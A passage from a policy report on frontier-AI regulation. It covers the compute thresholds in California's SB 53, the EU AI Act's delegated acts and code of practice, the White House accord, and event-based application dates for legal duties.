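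These proposals would make the choice of threshold more important. At present, a company just above the threshold mainly has to publish documents and report incidents, so covering too many models does limited harm. Shutdown orders or compulsory testing throughout training would burden a company far more. If California adopts such powers, it will probably need a low threshold for reporting and stricter criteria for the heavier requirements. Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

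### The dispute over a lower threshold

Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

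David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the lower threshold of 10²⁵ on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. Sacks argued that it would extend rules meant for the most advanced systems to much less capable ones. In his view, this would favour established companies, because large laboratories can easily absorb costs that would burden smaller firms and independent developers. EconoTimes put the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the compute of leading models.

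That comparison became weaker four days later. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, 10²⁵ is less than a factor of ten below them. Smaller models can also now do more than their compute suggests. If e is 3, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 is about as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁵ two years earlier. So the lower threshold would cover few models that people in 2024 would have called small.

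Sacks has a stronger argument about who would bear the cost of compliance, but much depends on how legislators draft the change. If they lowered the threshold only for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, a start-up with a model trained using 10²⁵ operations would have no new duties. If they lowered it in the basic definition of a frontier model, the start-up would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

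SB 53's revenue test for large developers is meant to limit such costs. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added the test in committee to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It was originally set at $100 million and is $500 million in the final law. Legislators who share Sacks's concern could keep that test and still lower the compute threshold. His objection would then apply mainly to mid-sized companies with revenue above $500 million but much smaller compliance departments than Anthropic's.

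Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, because a rule that every large laboratory can afford may well protect them all. But the same argument applies to a threshold of 10²⁶, which exempts most of the models of an efficient developer like Anthropic but would not do the same for a less efficient rival. It is hard to find a threshold that is neutral between companies.

### Other ways to define a frontier model

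Legislators could also replace compute with another measure or combine several. The alternatives differ in how well they identify risky models, whether a developer can predict its duties, and how easily an outsider can check the result.

| Definition | Accuracy | Predictability | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Declines as methods improve | High, known before training | Poor while developers keep figures secret |
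| Capability tests | High while the tests still work | Low, known only after training | Needs expert testers |
| Company revenue | Low, as it measures size | High, based on last year's accounts | Easy |
| Cost of training | Moderate | Fairly high | Depends on agreed prices |
| Distance from the current frontier | Good for finding the leaders, poor for a fixed level of danger | Low, depends on rivals | Needs data on every leading model |

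Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. A legal definition based on them would cover a distilled model that can help with a cyberattack and exempt a huge model that cannot. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop such a definition and update it regularly. But tests also go out of date, sometimes faster than compute thresholds, and a developer learns the result only once the model exists. By then the developer may have skipped precautions that the law would have required during training.

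Pretraining loss, the prediction error in the OpenAI data above, is a possible compromise. Developers can measure it before they finish a model. It reflects better methods as well as more compute, so an efficient developer could not avoid a loss threshold as easily as a compute threshold. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. He meant voluntary limits, but a law could use the same measure.

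Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its loss. Regulators would also need a common set of test texts. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which outsiders cannot use to check the results or compare another company's models.

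Revenue is far easier to verify, since accountants audit it, but it is a crude measure of risk. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it has sold anything, and California would not treat it as a large developer. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, addresses this gap with a longer list of criteria: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and a compute threshold of 10²⁶ that a commission could adjust. A company could hardly avoid all of these, but a large firm that uses AI without building frontier models might meet several, so the initiative adds a separate requirement about capability.

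A training-cost threshold falls between a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. The first version of New York's law set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs for a model to be covered, and SB 1047 set a $10 million threshold for models fine-tuned from a covered model. As chips become cheaper, the same budget buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach a cost threshold rises even if legislators do nothing. This keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders, but it worsens the problem of efficient models escaping regulation. SB 1047 would have added to this effect by raising its dollar amounts every year for inflation.

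The AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, and uses the 10²⁵ figure only to presume that a model has them. This wording cannot become outdated in the way a number can. But a developer cannot tell whether the law covers its model without knowing what its rivals' models can do, and a rival may release a better one a week before launch. A purely relative definition also stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier.

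Legislators could use compute to decide which developers must report and capability to decide which models need stricter safeguards. A large developer would tell the regulator in confidence about every training run above a low threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator would choose which models to test. A mistake in the threshold would then create some extra paperwork or delay the discovery of a risky model, but it would not by itself determine which safeguards apply. The AI Act's presumption works somewhat like this. This approach relies on a regulator with enough staff to examine the models, and neither the AI Office nor California has yet shown it can provide that staff.

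## Delegated acts and codes of practice

The EU's compute threshold is one of many details in the AI Act that the Commission can change by delegated act. For the duties on general-purpose AI models, the EU also relies on a voluntary code of practice. Legislators expected both tools to keep the rules current more easily than legislation could, but so far the substantial changes to the Act's text have come from legislation.

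### How a delegated act becomes law

The Commission can adopt a delegated act only if the parent law gives it the power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament and Council delegate changes to "non-essential elements" of a law, but they must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration. They must decide the essential elements themselves. The Court of Justice treats a rule as essential if it involves political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on surveillance of sea borders for that reason.

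Under Chapter XI of the European Union's AI Act, which covers delegated powers, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. These experts advise but cannot block the draft. The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously.

Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept these periods when it rewrote Article 97. The delegated act can enter into force sooner if both institutions say they will not object. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend the text, but either can revoke the Commission's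 delegated power at any time.

The Act fixes only the objection period, so any figure for the whole procedure is an estimate. If the Commission drafted a simple change in a month, took comments for another month and got early clearance within a third month, the change could take effect about three months after work began. A more typical act might take roughly eleven months: six for drafting and expert meetings, one for public comment, the full three for objections, and about three weeks between publication and entry into force. With a year of drafting and an extended objection period, the total would be closer to twenty months.

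Legislation was faster than this typical case in 2026. The Commission proposed the July amendment on 19 November 2025, according to its first yearly review of the Act's lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The amendment entered into force just over eight months later. The Commission could probably have completed a delegated act even faster with the same August deadline, but the comparison suggests that the procedure matters less than how badly the institutions want a change.

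### What the Commission can and cannot change

Article 97 lists every provision of the AI Act that gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts. The July amendment added two of them, Articles 2(13) and 30(2).

| Articles | What the Commission can change by delegated act |
|---|---|
| 2(13) | Which requirements overlap with product-safety law and can therefore be limited |
| 6(6) and 6(7) | The conditions under which a system in a listed use does not count as high-risk |
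| 7(1) and 7(3) | The uses on the high-risk list, within its eight areas |
| 11(3) and 47(5) | The contents of technical documentation and of the declaration of conformity |
| 30(2) | The categories that define which AI systems a testing body may assess |
| 43(5) and 43(6) | Assessment procedures, including whether more high-risk systems need an outside check |
| 51(3) and 52(4) | The compute threshold, other benchmarks, and the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk |
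| 53(5) and 53(6) | How GPAI providers measure and document their models |

Some of these are technical, but others could change a company's obligations a great deal. For example, the Commission could require an outside check of hiring systems, which providers can currently assess themselves.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

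Only Parliament and Council can change the prohibitions, the eight areas, the definitions, the main duties of GPAI providers, the application dates or the maximum fines, so the EU had to pass a law to ban "nudification" apps. It would need another law to cover AI agents that work outside the eight areas, or to require incident reports about models that a provider has never placed on the market, if the Act turns out not to cover those already. The Commission's powers mostly concern lists, numbers and forms, but the events of 2026 raised questions about the Act's scope.

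The July amendment also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission can limit the matching AI Act requirements where those laws protect people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Council of the European Union said the aim was to avoid duplication and make compliance easier.

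If the Commission adopts these acts on the last permitted day, the objection period will end in November 2027, or in February 2028 if Parliament or Council extends it. Manufacturers would then have six to nine months to find out which requirements apply to them before the rules take effect in August 2028. That is very little time for a medical device that needs certification. Moreover, the deadline is for relief from duties. The Act sets no comparable deadline for the Commission to tighten anything, although under *Article 51* it "shall" update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

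### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces the Act's timetable for reviews. Every year the Commission must assess whether the high-risk list and the prohibitions need to change. It must review the eight areas by 2 August 2028 and the Act as a whole by 2 August 2029, then repeat both reviews every four years. A separate report on enforcement is due by August 2031.

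The eight areas could therefore stay the same for a long time. If the Commission proposed a new area in August 2028, it could enter into force in spring 2029 if legislators moved as quickly as they did in 2026, or at the end of 2031 if they moved at the pace of the original Act. The Commission could propose a new area earlier, but the review schedule gives it no particular reason to.

The first yearly review shows how old a review's evidence can be when it is published. The European Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 and ran a public consultation that ended in July. It also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). It sent its report to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, almost a year after the incident data ended. According to the report, a fuller evaluation of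 the prohibitions will be possible once they have applied for at least a year, although they had already applied for more than fifteen months when the report came out.

The Commission set aside most of the incidents. Almost half fell outside the Act or came under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. It looked more closely at roughly 1,100 incidents, about 30% of the total, and found a considerable number that belonged to one of the eight areas but did not clearly match a listed use. Many of these involved political disinformation. Several respondents to the consultation were also worried about chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support, most of which the high-risk list does not cover.

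The Commission did not propose any additions to the high-risk list. Like most of the governments it consulted, it wanted to see how the high-risk rules worked first. That was reasonable in 2025, when the rules were due to apply the following year. They have since been postponed, which was meant to improve them, but the Commission may now have no practical experience on which to base updates to the list before 2028.

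One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law probably covered the risk and marked it for monitoring. Such a ban might not have applied to OpenAI's models in July 2026, because OpenAI did not intend them to attack anyone.

The review did find a gap in the prohibitions around sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Less than four weeks later, Parliament voted to ban systems that generate such material. The Council of the European Union noted that the institutions had already agreed the text, so the published review can hardly have prompted the ban.

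### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under the AI Act yet. In February 2026 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on an internal document that ranked the secondary rules the Commission planned for the year. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the first priority was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the GPAI rules, including fines and companies' procedural rights. A review of the compute threshold was also on the list.

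The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, a method for estimating energy use and further work on codes of practice. It was unclear whether this work would have to wait until 2027. The choice made sense because enforcement was only six months away, and better criteria are of little use to a regulator that cannot lawfully run an investigation. It looks worse now that Anthropic has disclosed how capable a model can be with relatively little training compute. Clearer criteria would help the Commission defend a decision to designate a model below the threshold.

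The Commission made progress on its first priority by publishing a draft of the enforcement procedure on 12 March 2026, less than five months before its powers began, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Under the draft, a company might have to stop monitoring what officials examine during an evaluation. Another provision would give evaluators every level of access that employees have, and one business association objected that access would then vary between providers. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the draft for providing "much-needed legal certainty".

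### How the EU updates its list of hazardous chemicals

The EU has used delegated acts much more regularly for chemicals. It keeps a list of substances with an official hazard classification, which determines the warnings on their labels and can trigger restrictions under other laws. A national authority or a company proposes a classification, and a committee of experts at the European Chemicals Agency has up to 18 months to give an opinion. The Commission then combines many substances into one delegated act, and it has updated the list about once a year since 2019.

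| Update | Commission adopts | Official Journal publishes | New classifications apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21st | October 2023 | January 2024 | September 2025 |
| 22nd | June 2024 | September 2024 | May 2026 |
| 23rd | April 2025 | June 2025 | February 2027 |

In all three cases, the act cleared Parliament and Council and reached the Official Journal within about three and a half months. The objection period for these acts is two months, one month shorter than under the AI Act. But the classifications did not apply until about 22 months after adoption, because companies were given time to relabel or reformulate their products. Including the experts' 18 months, a new classification can take more than three years from proposal to application.

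Delegated acts can be routine and still have their own long transition periods. Companies need less time to adapt to an updated AI rule if they only have to file a document than if they have to redesign a system. The Commission would have to decide the length of the transition for each change. If it lowered the compute threshold without a transition, a provider whose model was newly above the threshold would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

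Companies can also challenge a delegated act in court. In October 2019 the Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when people inhale it in certain powder forms. The classification applied from October 2021. Manufacturers and other companies sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled it, partly because experts had misjudged a key study. France and the Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025, almost six years after the Commission adopted the act.

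AI companies could bring similar cases over a compute threshold or an addition to the high-risk list. The chemicals experts had published studies and an established method for assessing them. The evidence that danger begins at any particular amount of compute is much weaker, so officials have a reason to be cautious about changing the threshold.

### The GPAI code of practice

Legislators avoided some of these difficulties by leaving the details of the GPAI duties to a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

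The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts led the working groups. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part, according to Uuk. The work began at the end of September 2024 and produced three public drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

The first code took a little over nine months, slightly longer than the 2026 amendment to the Act. The tasks were very different, since much of the amendment moved dates, while the code's drafters had to describe good practice in a field with little agreement on what that was. Still, a code isn't necessarily quick to write. Its main advantage over legislation should come later, because the AI Office can organise a revision without a Commission proposal, a vote in Parliament or an objection period.

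The short notice mattered less than it might have, because the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Without that delay, a company would have had just over three weeks to read the final text, decide whether to sign, and change its practices. Providers could use the year to learn the code, and its signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply it.

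More than twenty companies have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Over 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Many more organisations produce or publish such content than train frontier models.

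The Commission can also clarify the code without rewriting it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment divides this responsibility into four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report compares this division with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. Such guidance is useful but can also come late. This report came out on 28 October, more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began.

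### What a voluntary code cannot do

A code cannot create duties that the Act does not contain. If the Act turns out not to cover a model that its developer uses only internally, a revised code could include a commitment to report incidents with that model, but the Commission could not fine signatories for refusing. A code also cannot bind companies that do not sign it. Meta, which did not sign, has to comply with the Act but can choose different methods, which the AI Office then has to assess separately.

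Signing the code also gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission describes the code as a comparable practical tool. It had not yet asked the standards bodies to write standards for GPAI models. For now, the code is the most detailed official account of what the GPAI duties involve.

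The July amendment weakened the code in one respect. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amended version removes that power and calls for the Commission to publish its assessment of whether codes are adequate. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds the GPAI code inadequate, but it can no longer directly give a good voluntary code general validity. That power would have been useful if a major developer had refused to sign.

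Checking compliance is harder still. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, the signatories warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Updating the code would not solve this, because a company could report just as selectively under the new version.

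### The White House accord

The United States is trying voluntary commitments with much shorter deadlines. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

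These deadlines fall three and four months after the signing. The first state law on the subject, in Illinois, requires large developers to pay for audits starting in January 2028, so the accord could bring in auditors a year earlier. The auditors may not have much to audit against at first, because the companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. A company that misses one will have broken a promise to the administration, which may hurt it if it wants government contracts or favourable export rules. But the accord is not a statute and carries no fines, and a later president could abandon it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The EU's code is slower, but a company that leaves it still has to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it if it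 does not.

The accord also covers only the companies that agreed to it. These include six of the largest American developers and suppliers, so it may cover most American frontier AI development for now. But a new or foreign laboratory could remain outside it, whereas a delegated act would apply to every company within the law's scope.

### Whether delegated acts are too slow and political

Thibault Schrepel doubts that delegated acts can keep the AI Act current. He wrote in The Regulatory Review that the process is "slow and often politicized" in practice, and that the Commission creates bottlenecks because it decides how to revise the Act. He argued that no single authority can react quickly enough to hundreds of technical advances every month.

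He is right about the results so far. More than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission has not changed the compute threshold or the high-risk list. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, made a similar complaint after the summer's hacking incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his view that the Commission's working methods do not suit a technology that changes so fast. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, so he was not simply attacking a political opponent.

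But the updates to the chemicals list suggest that the formal procedure isn't the main cause of delay. A three-month wait after the Commission adopts an act is tolerable even for AI. Most of the time goes into gathering evidence and deciding what to do, and a new procedure would not remove that work. The chemicals list is updated regularly because national authorities and companies keep submitting proposals and a standing committee has to answer each one. Nobody outside the Commission can start the same process for the AI Act's high-risk list, though the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

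Schrepel's charge of politicisation is stronger. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold for a commercial rather than a technical reason, to help their own companies. Some politics is unavoidable, because a threshold determines who bears the costs of regulation and how much risk the public accepts. The Commission could still separate the evidence from the decision, as the American programmes of planned adaptation did. It could ask its scientific panel to publish a recommendation before governments start to lobby.

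Schrepel's proposed triggers for revision include a number of reported incidents and a level of compliance costs for small companies. The Commission's review shows how difficult it would be to choose the number of incidents. The OECD database relies mostly on news reports, and almost half the incidents in it had nothing to do with the AI Act or came under other laws. A trigger based on that count could go off because journalists had become more interested in AI. Confirmed reports from providers would be a better basis, but the Act's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems does not apply yet.

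### Democratic control

Making delegated acts faster would further weaken the already limited democratic control over important decisions made by officials. Parliament and Council can formally veto an act or take back the delegated power, but the Commission's text becomes law if they do nothing, and Parliament needs 361 votes to block it. Nor can they amend the text as they could a bill, for example by accepting a lower compute threshold but adding an exemption for small companies. They would have to reject the whole act and hope that the Commission writes a better one.

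Some of these decisions also matter more than the word "non-essential" suggests. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, many developers would no longer automatically have to test their models for systemic risk. That would be a political choice in the ordinary sense, even though legislators lawfully delegated it. The argument for delegation is that legislators also told the Commission what to consider, and a court can check whether it did. A court did so in the titanium dioxide case, but only a year after the classification had begun to apply.

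Parliament has less control over the code of practice than over delegated acts because it cannot veto the code. Involving a thousand participants makes drafting more open, but they don't answer to voters, and large companies can afford to send more people to more meetings than charities can. Parliament's lack of control is less of a risk here than with a delegated act because the code cannot add legal duties. The risk grows if the AI Office comes to treat the code as the only acceptable way to comply, because a text that Parliament never voted on would then work much like law.

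Legislators could reduce the problem by choosing the instrument to suit the type of decision. Test methods and documentation forms change often and seldom involve a conflict of values, so a code or a quick delegated act suits them. A change that adds or removes whole groups of companies deserves the full three months and a public hearing in Parliament. For an urgent danger, legislators could let the Commission act at once, with the measure lapsing after a few months unless Parliament and the Council approved it. In some fields, EU law already has an urgency procedure that lets a delegated act apply immediately while legislators can still object, but Article 97 of the AI Act does not include it.

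## Application dates that depend on events

Legislators who set a calendar date have to guess how long everyone will need to prepare. They can avoid guessing by making a duty apply when a defined event occurs, such as the publication of a technical standard, usually after a fixed notice period. They can also add a backstop, a date on which the duty applies even if the event has not happened. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation had no backstop and could not apply until an online portal was ready, which took more than five years. In 2025 the Commission proposed an event-based date with a backstop for the AI Act's high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

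### The standards that did not arrive

In May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. In June 2025, the Commission revised its request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed.

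The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development later that month. If the high-risk rules had applied on 2 August 2026 as planned, companies would have had to comply without any harmonised standards.

They could have done so legally, because the standards are voluntary and a provider can show in other ways that it meets the requirements. Laura Caroli, who had worked on Parliament's side of the AI Act negotiations, made this point in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) on the day the Commission published its proposal. She thought the member states' delays mattered more, since the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it.

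Governments had until August 2025 to settle which national bodies would supervise the Act, and some missed that deadline. In February 2026 Germany asked for more time, or for a pause before the Commission took action against late governments. The request appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects 21 governments' views on the postponement.

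### What the Commission proposed

Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, the Commission itself would have decided when "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available to companies. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied six months after that decision, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after it. Without a decision, or with a very late one, the rules would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

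The trigger was therefore a judgement by officials and did not depend on any particular standard. Harmonised standards, the Commission's own technical specifications and its guidelines could all count towards it, but the proposal did not define "adequate". The trigger also did not require national authorities to be in place, although their absence was one of the Commission's main reasons for the delay. The Commission could therefore have made the rules apply while several countries still had nobody to enforce them.

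The trigger could move the date only within a limited range. If the Commission had made its decision on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment entered into force, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from late January 2027, about ten months before the backstop. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date.

### Why governments preferred fixed dates

By February 2026 the Council's presidency had replaced the trigger with fixed dates, using the Commission's backstop dates. Germany agreed that companies needed standards first, but thought a flexible date would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for adequacy and a stronger role for governments in judging it. Ireland considered fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Estonia, Denmark and Sweden also supported them.

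The fixed dates could have been earlier. Germany preferred a twelve-month extension for both types of system, under which the stand-alone rules would have applied from August 2027, four months before the final date.

Austria wanted the requirements to apply on the original date, with only the penalties delayed. Authorities could then have advised companies and ordered corrections without fining them. The EU had already done something similar with the GPAI duties, which applied a year before the Commission could enforce them. Legislators did not adopt Austria's proposal for high-risk systems. The proposal would have protected people sooner, but small companies would have had to work out the requirements for themselves.

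A fixed date doesn't ensure that the preparatory work gets finished. Denmark pointed out that the Commission had already missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that the draft seemed to postpone this deadline as well. It asked for the guidelines at least six months before the rules applied. Estonia wanted the Commission to provide standards and guidelines early enough for companies to adjust before the new dates.

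Governments were less willing to delay the duty to mark synthetic content. The Commission had proposed six extra months for generative systems already on the market. Poland called this a "red line" and argued that regulators should respond quickly to emerging risks instead of postponing safeguards. Austria, Belgium and Greece also opposed the extension. The final law allowed four months.

Parliament accepted the postponement, though Caroli had expected a difficult passage there after the liberal, social democratic and Green groups reacted strongly to leaked drafts. Parliament's research service attributes the change to missing standards and unfinished national arrangements, the same problems the Commission had cited. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported the deal between Parliament and the Council on 7 May.

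The process created much of the uncertainty that governments wanted to avoid. Caroli noted that the Commission could have proposed the new dates separately, and thought this "quick fix" might have passed in a couple of months. Instead, the Commission combined the dates with disputed changes to data protection and AI literacy. Companies could not be certain until July 2026 whether they had to comply in August.

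Legislators probably lost little by dropping the trigger. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so the Commission would have found it hard to justify an early decision. Even the earliest possible decision would have made the rules apply only ten months sooner.

### Objections to the postponement

The Commission expected its proposal to have no effect on fundamental rights because the requirements would stay the same. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. But BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that people would be exposed to high-risk systems for much longer without the Act's safeguards, and might not know when an AI system had influenced a decision about them. BEUC is right that a delay affects rights even when the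 requirements stay the same.

BEUC also said that the companies calling for a pause were mainly responsible for the late standards. It cited an open letter from opponents of the delay, which is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Experts may also have been slow because they disagreed about how to test for qualities such as fairness.

If there had to be an extension, BEUC wanted it to be unconditional, strictly limited in time and non-renewable. The fixed dates meet the first two conditions. Legislators cannot guarantee that the extension won't be renewed, because Parliament and the Council can amend the Act again.

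Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the postponement for nearly the opposite reason in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act is too demanding and that its main faults are in its design. For example, the standards are meant to apply across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be nearly useless in another. Few organisations are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. In her view, a company that was waiting for a standard in August 2026 may still be waiting in December 2027.

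The first standard appeared a month after her article, so some of the missing work is getting done. But her objection also applies to event-based dates. If a duty starts when a standard is published, it starts even if the standard doesn't help a hospital or a school. The event has to include some check that the standard is usable, which again depends on someone's judgement.

### Who gains from controlling the event

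Suppose a law enters into force on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to test hiring systems for bias. The duty applies six months after a regulator certifies a test method or on a backstop date of 1 January 2029, whichever comes first.

| Case | Regulator certifies a method | Duty binds | Time to prepare with a certified method | Duty binds without a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 6 months | 1 September 2027 |
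| Late | 1 October 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 3 months | 1 April 2029 |
| Never | No date | 1 January 2029 | None | Never |

If certification slips from March 2027 to July 2028, the duty starts sixteen months later. A company that saves €200,000 a month by not testing would save €3.2 million from the delay. Caroli pointed out this incentive as soon as the Commission's proposal came out, writing that if she were a company, she would do her best to delay the standards until the backstop took over. Some companies could act on this incentive because their experts help write European standards.

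After July 2028, further delay to the test method no longer postpones the duty and leaves companies less time to prepare, so those that intend to comply would want the method quickly. Others might still prefer delay, because the lack of a test method would be a good argument for moving the backstop. The EU postponed the AI Act's original date for much the same reason.

Officials have reasons to wait too. Companies complain at once if a regulator certifies a method too early, but job applicants who lose protection because it acts too late may never know that the duty could have started sooner. Delay also hurts companies that prepared early, as it did some makers of medical devices.

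Legislators can reduce these problems by writing the criteria into the law, as Germany suggested, and by giving the certifying body a deadline to decide or explain why it cannot. They can also tie the start of each duty to its own event. The AI standard published in October 2026 covers quality management, so with six months' notice that duty could have started in April 2027, eight months before the rest. The duties would not be fully separate, because a quality management system has to cover other requirements that still lack standards.

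### Starting duties when compliance becomes cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, suggests tying some duties on AI developers to a different kind of event. These duties would start only when AI systems can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Its two authors, who generally disagree about how far to regulate AI, present this "automatability trigger" as a way to ease the trade-off between regulating too early and too late.

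California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its consumer privacy law. AI agents could reduce compliance costs by testing other models, monitoring for incidents, writing transparency reports and tracking changes in the law. This trigger would limit the cost of regulation for every company the law covers, whereas compute and revenue thresholds mostly ensure that only rich companies bear it.

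The paper illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary law against exporting certain models without permission. The law would cover a model if its training compute cost more than $10 million and it either made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. Human experts currently have to do much of the work of measuring these effects, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

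The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models it covers. The tool would have to meet several conditions, with figures that the paper offers only as placeholders:

- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- every company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
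- it produces a summary that a person can check

The accuracy condition would be very hard to verify. If a tool makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the tester would need about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and nobody is likely to have that many. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the sample clause allows "reasonable discretion", but then the start of the law would depend heavily on a political appointee. The sample clause also has no backstop, so an unwilling Secretary could delay the law indefinitely.

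This kind of trigger partly addresses the pacing problem, because the duty would start sooner if AI improved faster than legislators expected and made compliance cheaper. The paper concedes that this may fail, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. The duty would then not yet apply when people most needed it.

The authors acknowledge other limits. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, and some safety tests need human participants. Automation also cannot shorten a compulsory waiting period, such as six months before a developer may release a model's weights. Policymakers would find it difficult to measure how much a tool saves, and even harder to predict each company's savings.

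Application dates that depend on events suit expensive technical tests better than simple reporting. A company can already report a serious incident at little cost, so legislators have no good reason to delay that duty until AI improves.

### Measured triggers for revision

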